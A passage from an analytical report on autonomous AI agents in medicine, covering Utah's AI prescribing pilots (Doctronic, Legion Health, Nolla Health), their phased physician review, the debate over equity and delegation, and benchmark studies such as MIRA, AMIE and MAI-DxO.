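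How much this matters depends on what the agent replaces. When a doctor clears a colleague's queue of refill requests, no visit takes place, so the agent's questions may be the only ones anyone asks the patient. In heart failure, daily weight readings could also reveal some changes between appointments, though not a bruise. Researchers could compare the two by giving some patients a visit and others the agent, then counting every serious new diagnosis over the next year, including those unrelated to the drug.

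### Two standards of care

Leanna Knight, a delegate for doctors in training, warned the June meeting of a system in which "vulnerable patients get algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation". Richer patients would still see a doctor, with AI as an extra. Officials could also describe a poor district as served once it had an agent, and stop looking for a doctor.

The first American projects do not fully fit this pattern. Doctronic's renewals go to people who already have a prescription, and Kaiser Permanente plans to test heart-failure agents on patients who have doctors. But officials in Utah have promoted their trial partly as help for rural areas, and the case for full autonomy is strongest in the poorest countries, so Knight's prediction could still come true.

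Equal treatment is a reasonable demand, but requiring a doctor does not make one available where patients now get no care. Rich patients still see a doctor while poor patients get nothing, which is a wider gap than the one Knight fears. If an agent does better than no care, refusing it for the sake of equality harms the patients the refusal is meant to protect.

Consent is a harder problem. AMA policy would have clinics tell patients at the start that they are dealing with AI, and let them ask for a review by a licensed clinician. Where there is no clinician, patients cannot get that review. A patient who can choose only between an agent and no care may sensibly choose the agent, but her agreement does not show that it is good enough. A health ministry, an insurer or the clinic's owner decides whether to use the agent, while the patient bears the risk to her health if it is wrong.

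The same error can also do more harm in a poor place. If an agent wrongly clears a patient with pneumonia, she can go to an emergency department when she gets worse if she lives in a city, but she may die if she lives in a village six hours from a hospital. Poor patients are also less likely to find a lawyer, and the first people to use an agent suffer the failures that its developers learn from to improve it for later customers.

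These are good reasons to require local testing, a working route to a hospital and compensation that does not depend on a lawsuit. They also justify one kind of equal standard, which is that a company should not give a poor district an agent that has failed the safety tests a rich district would demand for the same task. But they do not justify leaving a district without care when an agent has passed those tests and would be better than no care.

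### Money for doctors

The last objection is that buying agents could lead governments to cut specialist training. Training a specialist takes more than a decade from the start of medical school, while a minister can buy an agent this year and announce it before the next election. If the agent looks adequate, the minister may be tempted to save money by cutting training posts. A country that cut these posts would later have fewer doctors to treat the cases the agent hands over or to notice its mistakes. The AMA's August framework accordingly makes preparing future physicians, with expertise independent of the technology, one of the profession's lasting responsibilities.

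This remains a prediction, as neither the AMA's documents nor the Northwestern commentary gives an example of a hospital or government cutting specialist training because it had deployed an agent. The lack of examples is weak reassurance, since few autonomous agents are in use and a change in training would take years to affect the number of specialists. Money can also go to stopgaps without AI, as it already does in British radiology departments.

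The shortage of specialists existed before the agents did. A training post funded today will not produce a specialist until the late 2030s, so a country could use agents now and train doctors for later if it paid for both. Agents might increase the need for specialists by finding more patients who need surgery.

Whether agents displace doctors will depend largely on who pays for the agents and from which budget. A funder worried about displacement could fund an agent only if the district keeps its training posts for doctors, and could publish the number of posts each year alongside the agent's results.

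## The case for delegating authority task by task, and Utah's test of it

Some people in this dispute accept neither position. They would let an agent perform one narrow task without approval once there is evidence that it does so safely where it will be used, and would withdraw permission if conditions there changed. An agent might then book follow-up tests on its own for years without ever being allowed to choose an antibiotic.

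*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the work by patient instead. The system would act alone on some cases and support a clinician on the rest. ChestLink, the program that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, works roughly this way.

### A scope of practice and a safety case

A nurse's or pharmacist's scope of practice sets out what their licence allows. Liu and Liu adapt the idea to software in an automation scope of practice, which lists the actions a system may take and under what conditions. In the rural clinic described earlier, one entry might allow the agent to start either of two antibiotics in adults with mild pneumonia, provided the X-ray came from the clinic's usual machine and a doctor at the district hospital was on call. A patient on warfarin would fall outside the entry,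 so the agent would draft her prescription for the doctor to sign.

Each permission would rest on an autonomy safety case. A safety case, as used in fields such as rail and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Liu and Liu's version ties the permission to evidence from the place where the agent works and sets out the remaining risks. The evidence could include how well the agent reads images from the clinic's X-ray machine, how often local doctors agree with its prescriptions, and how quickly the hospital answers a call. Because this evidence is local, a clinic in another country could not simply copy the safety case.

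If a condition fails, the people in charge can withhold the action, suspend it or move it down a level. If the clinic replaced its X-ray machine, for instance, the agent would go back to only drafting prescriptions until someone had checked how it reads the new machine's images. That works if a doctor can take over, but in a village without one, suspending the agent may leave patients untreated. The scope of practice would therefore also need to specify what the nurse should do in the meantime.

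Someone also has to decide which tasks qualify. In the procedure from *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a hospital assigns each task a tier, then raises the level of review if an error could be severe, irreversible or urgent, if the information conflicts, or if fairness between patients is at stake. Tier 0 tasks, such as high-stakes judgements about diagnosis and treatment, stay with a physician. Much of a cardiologist's work would fall in this tier. A hospital that applies this procedure strictly could therefore keep agents from doing the work that nobody is available to do in places without specialists.

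There is little evidence for any of this yet. Liu and Liu use their examples to illustrate how to classify a task, not to prove that delegating it is safe. They want independent researchers to test whether different people would classify the same task the same way, and to measure how much work the scheme would create. Utah has come closest to trying the idea on real patients.

### Utah's sandbox law

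The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and gave it a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that waives some rules for a limited, monitored trial of a product. A company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the potential benefits to consumers outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan for monitoring those risks. Its agreement with the office must state the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company tells consumers and what it reports. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. A trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

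An agreement of this kind is close to a scope of practice for a single product, with an expiry date, although the law does not use Liu and Liu's terms. The profession's regulator, which for medicine is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign it.

A state can waive only its own rules, and the FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. Some experts think Doctronic's system falls under the agency's authority. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

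### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic and Utah signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

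The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against Doctronic for its renewals, or against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue.

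A patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the label, checks that the name matches hers, and searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks her what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, her other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can send it back to a physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

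The original list had 192 entries, including statins, asthma inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. It also left out warfarin, so the agent could not renew that drug for the woman in the rural clinic.

### When the physician stops checking first

The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before anything reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Phase one would be at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, and the other two at A3.

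The state later changed the threshold for advancing the pilot from 250 filled prescriptions in total to 250 within each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group now advances separately, and the office must still approve the move. This is a large improvement, because under a single total, 250 uneventful renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have allowed the pilot to advance for a blood thinner even though physicians had checked few of its renewals.

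But the agreement counted patients, not prescriptions. Doctronic says many people come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. The groups may also be broad. If they follow the nine classes in the original drug list, aspirin is in the same group as the blood thinner apixaban, so aspirin renewals would count toward releasing apixaban.

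A count of cases also doesn't set a standard for performance. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but gives no figure that the system must reach. The state says the company has to perform well before it advances, which leaves the office to decide how well is good enough.

### The first results

Utah published its first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

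| Result | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first physician agrees | about 655 |
| First physician wants more information, second approves | about 43 |
| Neither physician approves | about 22 |
| System escalates, physician agrees | about 193 |
| System escalates, physician finds this overcautious | about 87 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They therefore had a reason to want the system to succeed. The state has started an independent review.

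The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, which could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A second physician might also have rejected some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. The 91% figure is the fairer measure, but physicians judged each renewal on the information that the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and no record showed it, the physician would not have known about it either.

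But physicians often disagree with each other. The second reviewer overruled the first in about two-thirds of the contested cases. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah showed to the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. If the independent review confirms this, some of the 9% reflects disagreement among physicians rather than mistakes by the system.

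About three months after the launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. We can infer little from this about how safe the system would be acting alone, since a physician was there to stop a bad renewal. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefit, such as accounts of help in several languages and at any hour.

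The escalation rate limits how much work the agent can take off physicians. The specialist in the earlier calculation could approve 35,200 cases a year at 20 an hour. If she instead handled only the escalated cases and a 10% sample of the renewals, she would see about 35% of all requests at Doctronic's rates, so the agent could take about 100,000 requests a year. That is nearly three times as many, but well short of the tenfold gain possible if no cases were escalated. Escalated cases would probably also take longer than routine ones, which would reduce the gain.

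If the agent renewed the prescriptions that physicians thought it had been too cautious about, the total would rise to nearly 130,000. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The office has the stronger argument, because the physicians checked the more cautious system, and the results may no longer apply if the company changes it.

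### The licensing board's demand

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the state on the regulation of doctors. Its head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports in January. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure that the drug still works and the dose is still right.

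The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office had adopted many of their suggestions. They also told the board that its letter should have come out of a public meeting, but invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

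Physicians were still reviewing renewals before they went out, which was a good argument against suspending phase one but a weak answer to the board's wider concern. The purpose of the pilot is to find out whether physicians can safely stop, and their continued review does not show that they can. The state also gave a more relevant reply, that the agent asks about the things on the board's list and escalates complicated cases. In April it was still unclear whether the agent does this well enough, and the board had good reason to want a say before phase two began.

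Doctronic's proposal promised to share its results with the medical board, which makes the failure to consult the board before launch harder to defend. The two sides have since set up a working group, and the state now brings new proposals to that group before approving them.

### Health records and chronic disease

Critics also objected that Doctronic is not required to see a patient's full health record. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described what the agent can miss without one. A pharmacy record shows which drugs the patient collected. A full record may also show that her kidneys are getting worse, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the drug last month. It may show that someone taking an antidepressant has been newly diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug unsuitable.

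The office considered three options. It could allow a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free video visit. It could have the agent recommend these steps and record the reason if the patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot as it was. It chose the second option, partly because it expected patients' reasons for declining to be useful evidence.

In its comparison with ordinary refills, the office conceded that missing data matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. A dose may no longer be right if the patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed since the last visit. The office accepted that one look at a pharmacy record and one conversation with an AI system do not reliably capture such changes.

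The office's answer was that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list does not fully bear this out. The memorandum itself gives metformin, a diabetes drug, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant, and metformin is on the list. So are several drugs for which the office went on to propose tests or visits:

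| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
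| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a water tablet | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules are the clearest example in Utah of authority that depends on the task. Renewing apixaban carries different risks from renewing an allergy tablet, and the proposed safeguards reflect that. They also partly undo the decision on health records, because the agent could not renew apixaban without recent laboratory results. A patient with no regular doctor would have to get a blood test and see a physician, perhaps by video, to keep using the service. For the riskier drugs, the agent could save some appointments but would still depend on a doctor.

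The office has since confirmed that it removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The memorandum also called for changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which had disclaimed liability for malpractice.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah's second prescribing pilot is with Legion Health and covers only maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as common antidepressants. Most of the state's counties have a shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's agent cannot renew antipsychotics or any controlled substance, including benzodiazepines. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

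In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will assess patients and plan exercises for pelvic floor therapy, according to the state's published answers and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Nolla Health's system goes further than any of the refill pilots because it will diagnose acne and write the first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). It may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

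The pilots ask for different amounts of proof:

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Agreement required | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | A physician reviews 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure in the agreement | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | A physician reviews 250 requests | Above 98%, then above 99% in the next phase | The next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample |
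| Nolla Health | Two independent physicians review every prescription | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stop | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both of the other companies' tests, and its 97% rate would fail Legion's. The comparison is rough because the companies may measure agreement differently. Even so, it is hard to see why a pilot covering blood thinners and heart drugs should have no numerical threshold when a pilot covering acne creams has one.

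The newer pilots also have a clearer rule for withdrawing authority. A company running a pilot like Nolla's must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The autonomous part of the service then stops, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This closely resembles the downgrading that Liu and Liu propose.

The state has also signed contracts with two larger institutions, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has announced outside evaluators to vet new proposals, and that independent auditors will examine records of the agents' decisions. The state's slides for the medical board mention about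 40 new proposals. If the evaluators publish their findings, they could correct the main weakness of the first results, which is that they came from the company's own staff.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three October pilots could eventually provide care without human review. As far as the public record shows, none of Utah's agents has done so yet. Doctronic, the most closely watched autonomous prescriber in the United States, was still in phase one seven months after its launch, although in July the company had expected to move to full automation soon. Its first term ended in October 2026. By early December there was no public report that the term had been extended, that Doctronic had moved to phase two, or that it had issued a prescription renewal before a physician reviewed it. On this evidence, Doctronic has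 only drafted prescriptions.

The state says that every refill will carry a physician's name. But in later phases a physician may approve renewals through a standing protocol that the system follows, so the name will not show whether a physician has read a particular renewal.

Draft legislation that the office posted on 24 November defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, an assistive system takes no clinical action without a provider's decision. A directive system can act before a provider has reviewed the case, but it must follow an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without such a review. The draft is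 for the 2027 session and may change, but it would put something like Liu and Liu's delegation boundary into law.

### One licence or many permissions

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford and a member of the state's advisory group on AI in healthcare, has raised concerns about the design of Doctronic's pilot. In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary summarised by TechTarget, she warns of scope creep, in which a vendor may be able to change a product substantially after a health system has accepted it, without the scrutiny it first faced. She also finds the contract unclear about who is responsible for an injury.

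Her warning applies to the tasks as well as the software. Within a year, Utah went from refills of existing drugs to first prescriptions for acne, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines such as GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and weight loss. Supporters of the middle view could reply that delegation should expand this way, because each new task needs its own agreement. That reply is fair only if the evidence from one task arrives before the state approves the next. Utah approved Nolla's first prescriptions before any refill pilot had publicly reported results for refills issued without prior review. The requirement for two physicians partly makes up for the missing evidence.

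Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has a more basic objection. He told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants AI systems to meet standards similar in rigour to those for human doctors, who train for years and pass common examinations before they may prescribe. In *Health Affairs*, he argued for a licensing framework to set those standards.

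The differences between Utah's pilots support Bressman's call for common standards. Three companies negotiated three different tests, and the published terms give no reason for the differences. But a single licence would require assuming that software that renews statins well can also cope with much of the rest of medicine. An examiner can reasonably expect that of a doctor tested on a sample of medicine, but nobody can safely assume it of software. A common standard for each type of task would meet Bressman's concern without that assumption. The long-term models the state is considering include a version of his idea, in which the FDA would evaluate the software before a monitored "digital residency". The state has also listed clinical trials and supervision by a collaborating physician.

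### A refill is not a specialist's opinion

Renewing an existing prescription by text is very different from a multimodal specialist's work. Doctronic's agent does not read scans or heart tracings, and the only picture it needs for its clinical decision is a photograph of a label. Another prescriber has already examined the patient, made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose. The agent has to notice whether anything has changed. If it misses a change, the patient may continue a drug she should have stopped, which can be dangerous, but the agent cannot get the original diagnosis wrong.

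The pilots can still answer some questions that matter for more ambitious agents. They can show whether a company reports its mistakes, whether an agent hands over the right cases, and whether regulators hold a product back when its results are poor. If phase two begins, the retrospective reviews will show how many renewals a physician would have stopped. The state could also learn whether patients in rural counties and people without a regular doctor use the service, or whether it mainly saves time for people who already have a regular doctor.

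Utah's pilots cannot show that an agent can recognise heart failure on a scan or decide whether a patient needs surgery. Nolla's pilot comes closer because its system makes a diagnosis, but the condition is mild acne, which is common and rarely dangerous. The pilots also cannot show what happens where help is missing, because a patient in Utah can reach a physician by video and a pharmacist can stop a renewal. In a district that has never had a specialist, many patients have no diagnosis and no earlier prescription for an agent to renew. Without a comparison group, the state will also struggle to tell whether patients took their medicines more reliably than they would have otherwise.

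## How accurate the agents are on simulated and recorded cases

The evidence that an agent could do a specialist's harder work, such as finding the cause of an unexplained illness, comes mostly from simulations and old records. Nobody can get hurt in these tests, and researchers can give an agent and a group of doctors the same case. In most of these tests, the agent has matched or beaten the doctors. It is much less clear how far these results would hold in a clinic.

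### From first complaint to hospital admission

MIRA, which researchers at Dresden University of Technology developed with several partners, is the closest match so far to the agent in the rural clinic. It is a language model connected to a sealed test copy of a hospital record system. Its eleven tools let it choose from more than 85,000 actions, including laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions, operations and admissions. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the team rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases in this system. A second AI program played each patient, answering MIRA's questions from the real patient's documented history. MIRA then ordered tests, interpreted the results and wrote a treatment plan.

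The cases covered eight diseases, and MIRA named the right one 88.9% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools. On those, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified specialists. A mixed group of specialists and doctors still in training scored 71.1%. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes the 78.1% to six doctors, but the group was very small either way.

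MIRA's accuracy varied a lot between diseases. It recognised 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias, which the doctors also found harder. So MIRA did worst on patients like the woman with a fever and a cough. This may be partly because a scan or an operation usually shows whether someone has appendicitis, while doctors often diagnose pneumonia from several signs that are each inconclusive.

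In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol reports that MIRA ordered the right procedure, such as removing an inflamed appendix, in 53.5% of cases, compared with 38.3% for the specialists. MIRA still got nearly half of these decisions wrong. Its prescribing was much better. Of the 468 medicines it ordered, all but about one (99.8%) suited the patient's illness, allergies, other drugs and kidney function.

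MIRA never sent home a patient who needed to be in hospital. It also admitted more patients than the doctors did, which Topol attributes to it having no economic reason to turn them away. A system that admitted everyone would never miss such a patient either, so this record means little without a count of unnecessary admissions. An unnecessary admission wastes a bed in a city, but it may cost a family six hours from the hospital more than they can afford.

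### Treatment over several visits

Google's AMIE had already done better than primary care doctors in diagnostic conversations. A second study, which *Nature* published in June 2026 together with MIRA's, extends the system to planning treatment after a diagnosis. One part of AMIE chats with the patient while a slower part works in the background with the text of more than 600 clinical guidelines. The slower part drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one, which takes about 80 seconds.

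Actors played the patients by text chat in 100 cases, each with three visits about two days apart. Twenty-one primary care doctors served as the comparison group. Reviewers rated AMIE's plans appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit and 98% at the third, compared with 72% and 81% for the doctors. The formal conclusion was only that AMIE's management was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the doctors' by more than a margin set in advance.

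Much of AMIE's lead came from giving more detail. One doctor wrote only that the patient should have an antibiotic, while AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and duration, and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy. A nurse working alone could follow AMIE's plan more safely. But the doctor may well have known the dose, and would have had to state it on a real prescription. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, similarly said that many of the advantages lay in "precision and completeness of plans" rather than clear differences in clinical correctness.

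The scoring also suited AMIE, because the reviewers judged how closely each plan followed guidelines that the system was built to consult and cite. Topol objects that guidelines address the majority of patients and often rest on expert opinion. A patient who halves her tablets to save money may need something that no guideline recommends.

AMIE did worse on a new test of drug knowledge. Neither AMIE nor the doctors reached 75%, even on the easier questions. On the harder ones, AMIE scored 58% and doctors with reference books scored 48%. The test used exam questions rather than real prescriptions, but the scores are a good reason to give an agent a separate interaction checker, as in the rural clinic, instead of relying on the language model's recall.

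Google's researchers also tried the same design with a newer language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it performed almost no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The newer model could already do most of what the guidelines, drafts and special training had added to the old one. Other developers could therefore probably match AMIE without Google's engineering. An agent's accuracy may also rise or fall substantially when its owner replaces the underlying model.

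### Choosing the next test

Most medical AI receives the symptoms, laboratory results and imaging all at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) points out. A doctor starts with much less and has to decide what to find out. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test of that skill from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system begins with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

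A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

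Microsoft's system for this test, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth argues for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks for inconsistencies.

Suppose pneumonia has a 40% probability on the list, and a chest X-ray has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A shadow on the film would raise the probability to 86%, and a clear film would lower it to 7%. The X-ray is worth ordering because either result would change what the doctor does next. A test that would leave the probability near 40% whatever the result would waste money.

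In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model to simulate the panel, considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

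*Science* published the current version of the MAI-DxO study in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

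### Agreement with doctors on past visits

Hayat and colleagues, who include Doctronic's two founders, compared the company's system with board-certified clinicians on 500 consecutive visits in online urgent care, the company's own market. This sample of ordinary patients is much closer to daily practice than a set of journal cases. The system's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%.

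The gap between those two figures reflects roughly 90 visits in which the system and the clinician disagreed about the illness but agreed about what to do. That is plausible in urgent care, where a cold and a mild viral bronchitis both call for rest and fluids. The 99.2% would probably not hold in specialist work, where treatment depends much more on the exact diagnosis. Doctronic appears to cite this figure for its prescribing service, but the study covered urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals.

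Another language model did much of the judging, without knowing which plan came from whom, and experts reviewed the disagreements. The experts preferred the system's answer in 36.1% of those cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and rated the rest as equal. They therefore favored the system in about 34 of the 500 visits and the clinicians in about nine. Because the study measured agreement, a case in which the system and the clinician agreed on a wrong answer would count as a success. If the clinicians had read notes from the AI's interview first, some of the agreement may have come from doctors following the system.

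### Images and written reports

A multimodal agent is supposed to read the X-ray itself, but only two of the main studies gave the agent actual images. One tested an earlier version of AMIE. The other, *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), was a simulation at the Wharton School.

| Test | What the agent worked from | Actual images? |
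|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Text from hospital records, including written scan reports | No |
| AMIE, three visits | Text chat with actors | No |
| AMIE, multimodal version | Text chat, skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | Yes |
| MAI-DxO | The gatekeeper's written answers | No |
| Doctronic | Urgent-care telehealth visits | No result reported for images |
| Wharton simulation | Screenshots, sound and text | Yes |

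When MIRA ordered a scan, it received a radiologist's written report instead of the image. A report of "consolidation in the left lower lobe" strongly suggests pneumonia, and the hard part is seeing the consolidation on the film. The places with the strongest case for an autonomous agent have almost no one to write that report. If every case depended on an image, an image reader got 90% of films right, and MIRA never recovered from a wrong reading, its accuracy would fall from 87.8% to about 79%. That is almost the same as the specialists' score when they had a radiologist's report.

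AMIE's three-visit study used only text to keep reviewers from knowing whether a doctor or a machine had handled the case. Google's researchers had tested images separately, in 105 scenarios where actors sent AMIE smartphone photographs of skin problems, heart tracings or clinical documents during the chat. Specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on seven of nine measures of how they handled this material. This is the best direct evidence for a multimodal agent in primary care, but it does not cover X-rays or CT scans.

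The Wharton test came closer to simulating a whole emergency. Meincke and colleagues connected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, to BodyInteract, a program that trains doctors on virtual patients. The model received the screen images and sounds and chose actions through the same interface as a human user. It treated four virtual patients, who had pneumonia, a stroke, heart failure and low blood sugar. The researchers compared its performance with that of medical students, in more than 14,000 attempts, and of one emergency physician.

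In this simulation, the agent cannot see the patient's true condition. It sees only signs, such as blood pressure or lung sounds, and uses them to assign a probability to each possible condition. It can then look for more information or start treatment, but both take time, and the patient may get worse while it waits. Meincke and colleagues point out that patients in the earlier AMIE work and MAI-DxO's test stayed stable, and that every result came back at the next step, whereas a blood result in a rural clinic may take two days.

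The model stabilised its patients and matched or beat the students on the share of cases completed, speed and accuracy. Its actions were close to the physician's. Its stated confidence was roughly calibrated: diagnoses to which it assigned an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. Calibration is valuable in an agent working alone because the agent can hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. But the researchers measured calibration on only three emergency cases, far too few to rely on.

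The agent talked to its simulated patients less than the students or the physician did. The simulation did not require this conversation to complete a case, so the agent lost little by talking less. With a real patient, it might have missed a symptom the patient had not thought to mention, such as breathlessness on the stairs.

### Clear answers and known diagnoses

Simulated patients are easier to question than real ones. MIRA's developers acknowledge that their patient program may have given answers "more structured than real speech of patients in emergency departments", but MIRA's performance held steady when they tested it on simulated patients who were anxious or paranoid, denied their diagnosis, or spoke only German or French.

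Those changes affected how the simulated patient spoke, but the facts still came from the hospital record. A doctor had already questioned the real patient and written down what seemed important. If that doctor had never asked about warfarin, the simulated patient would have had no information about it. In the rural clinic, no doctor has questioned the patient beforehand, so the agent has to work out which facts matter by questioning someone who may not know the name of her tablets.

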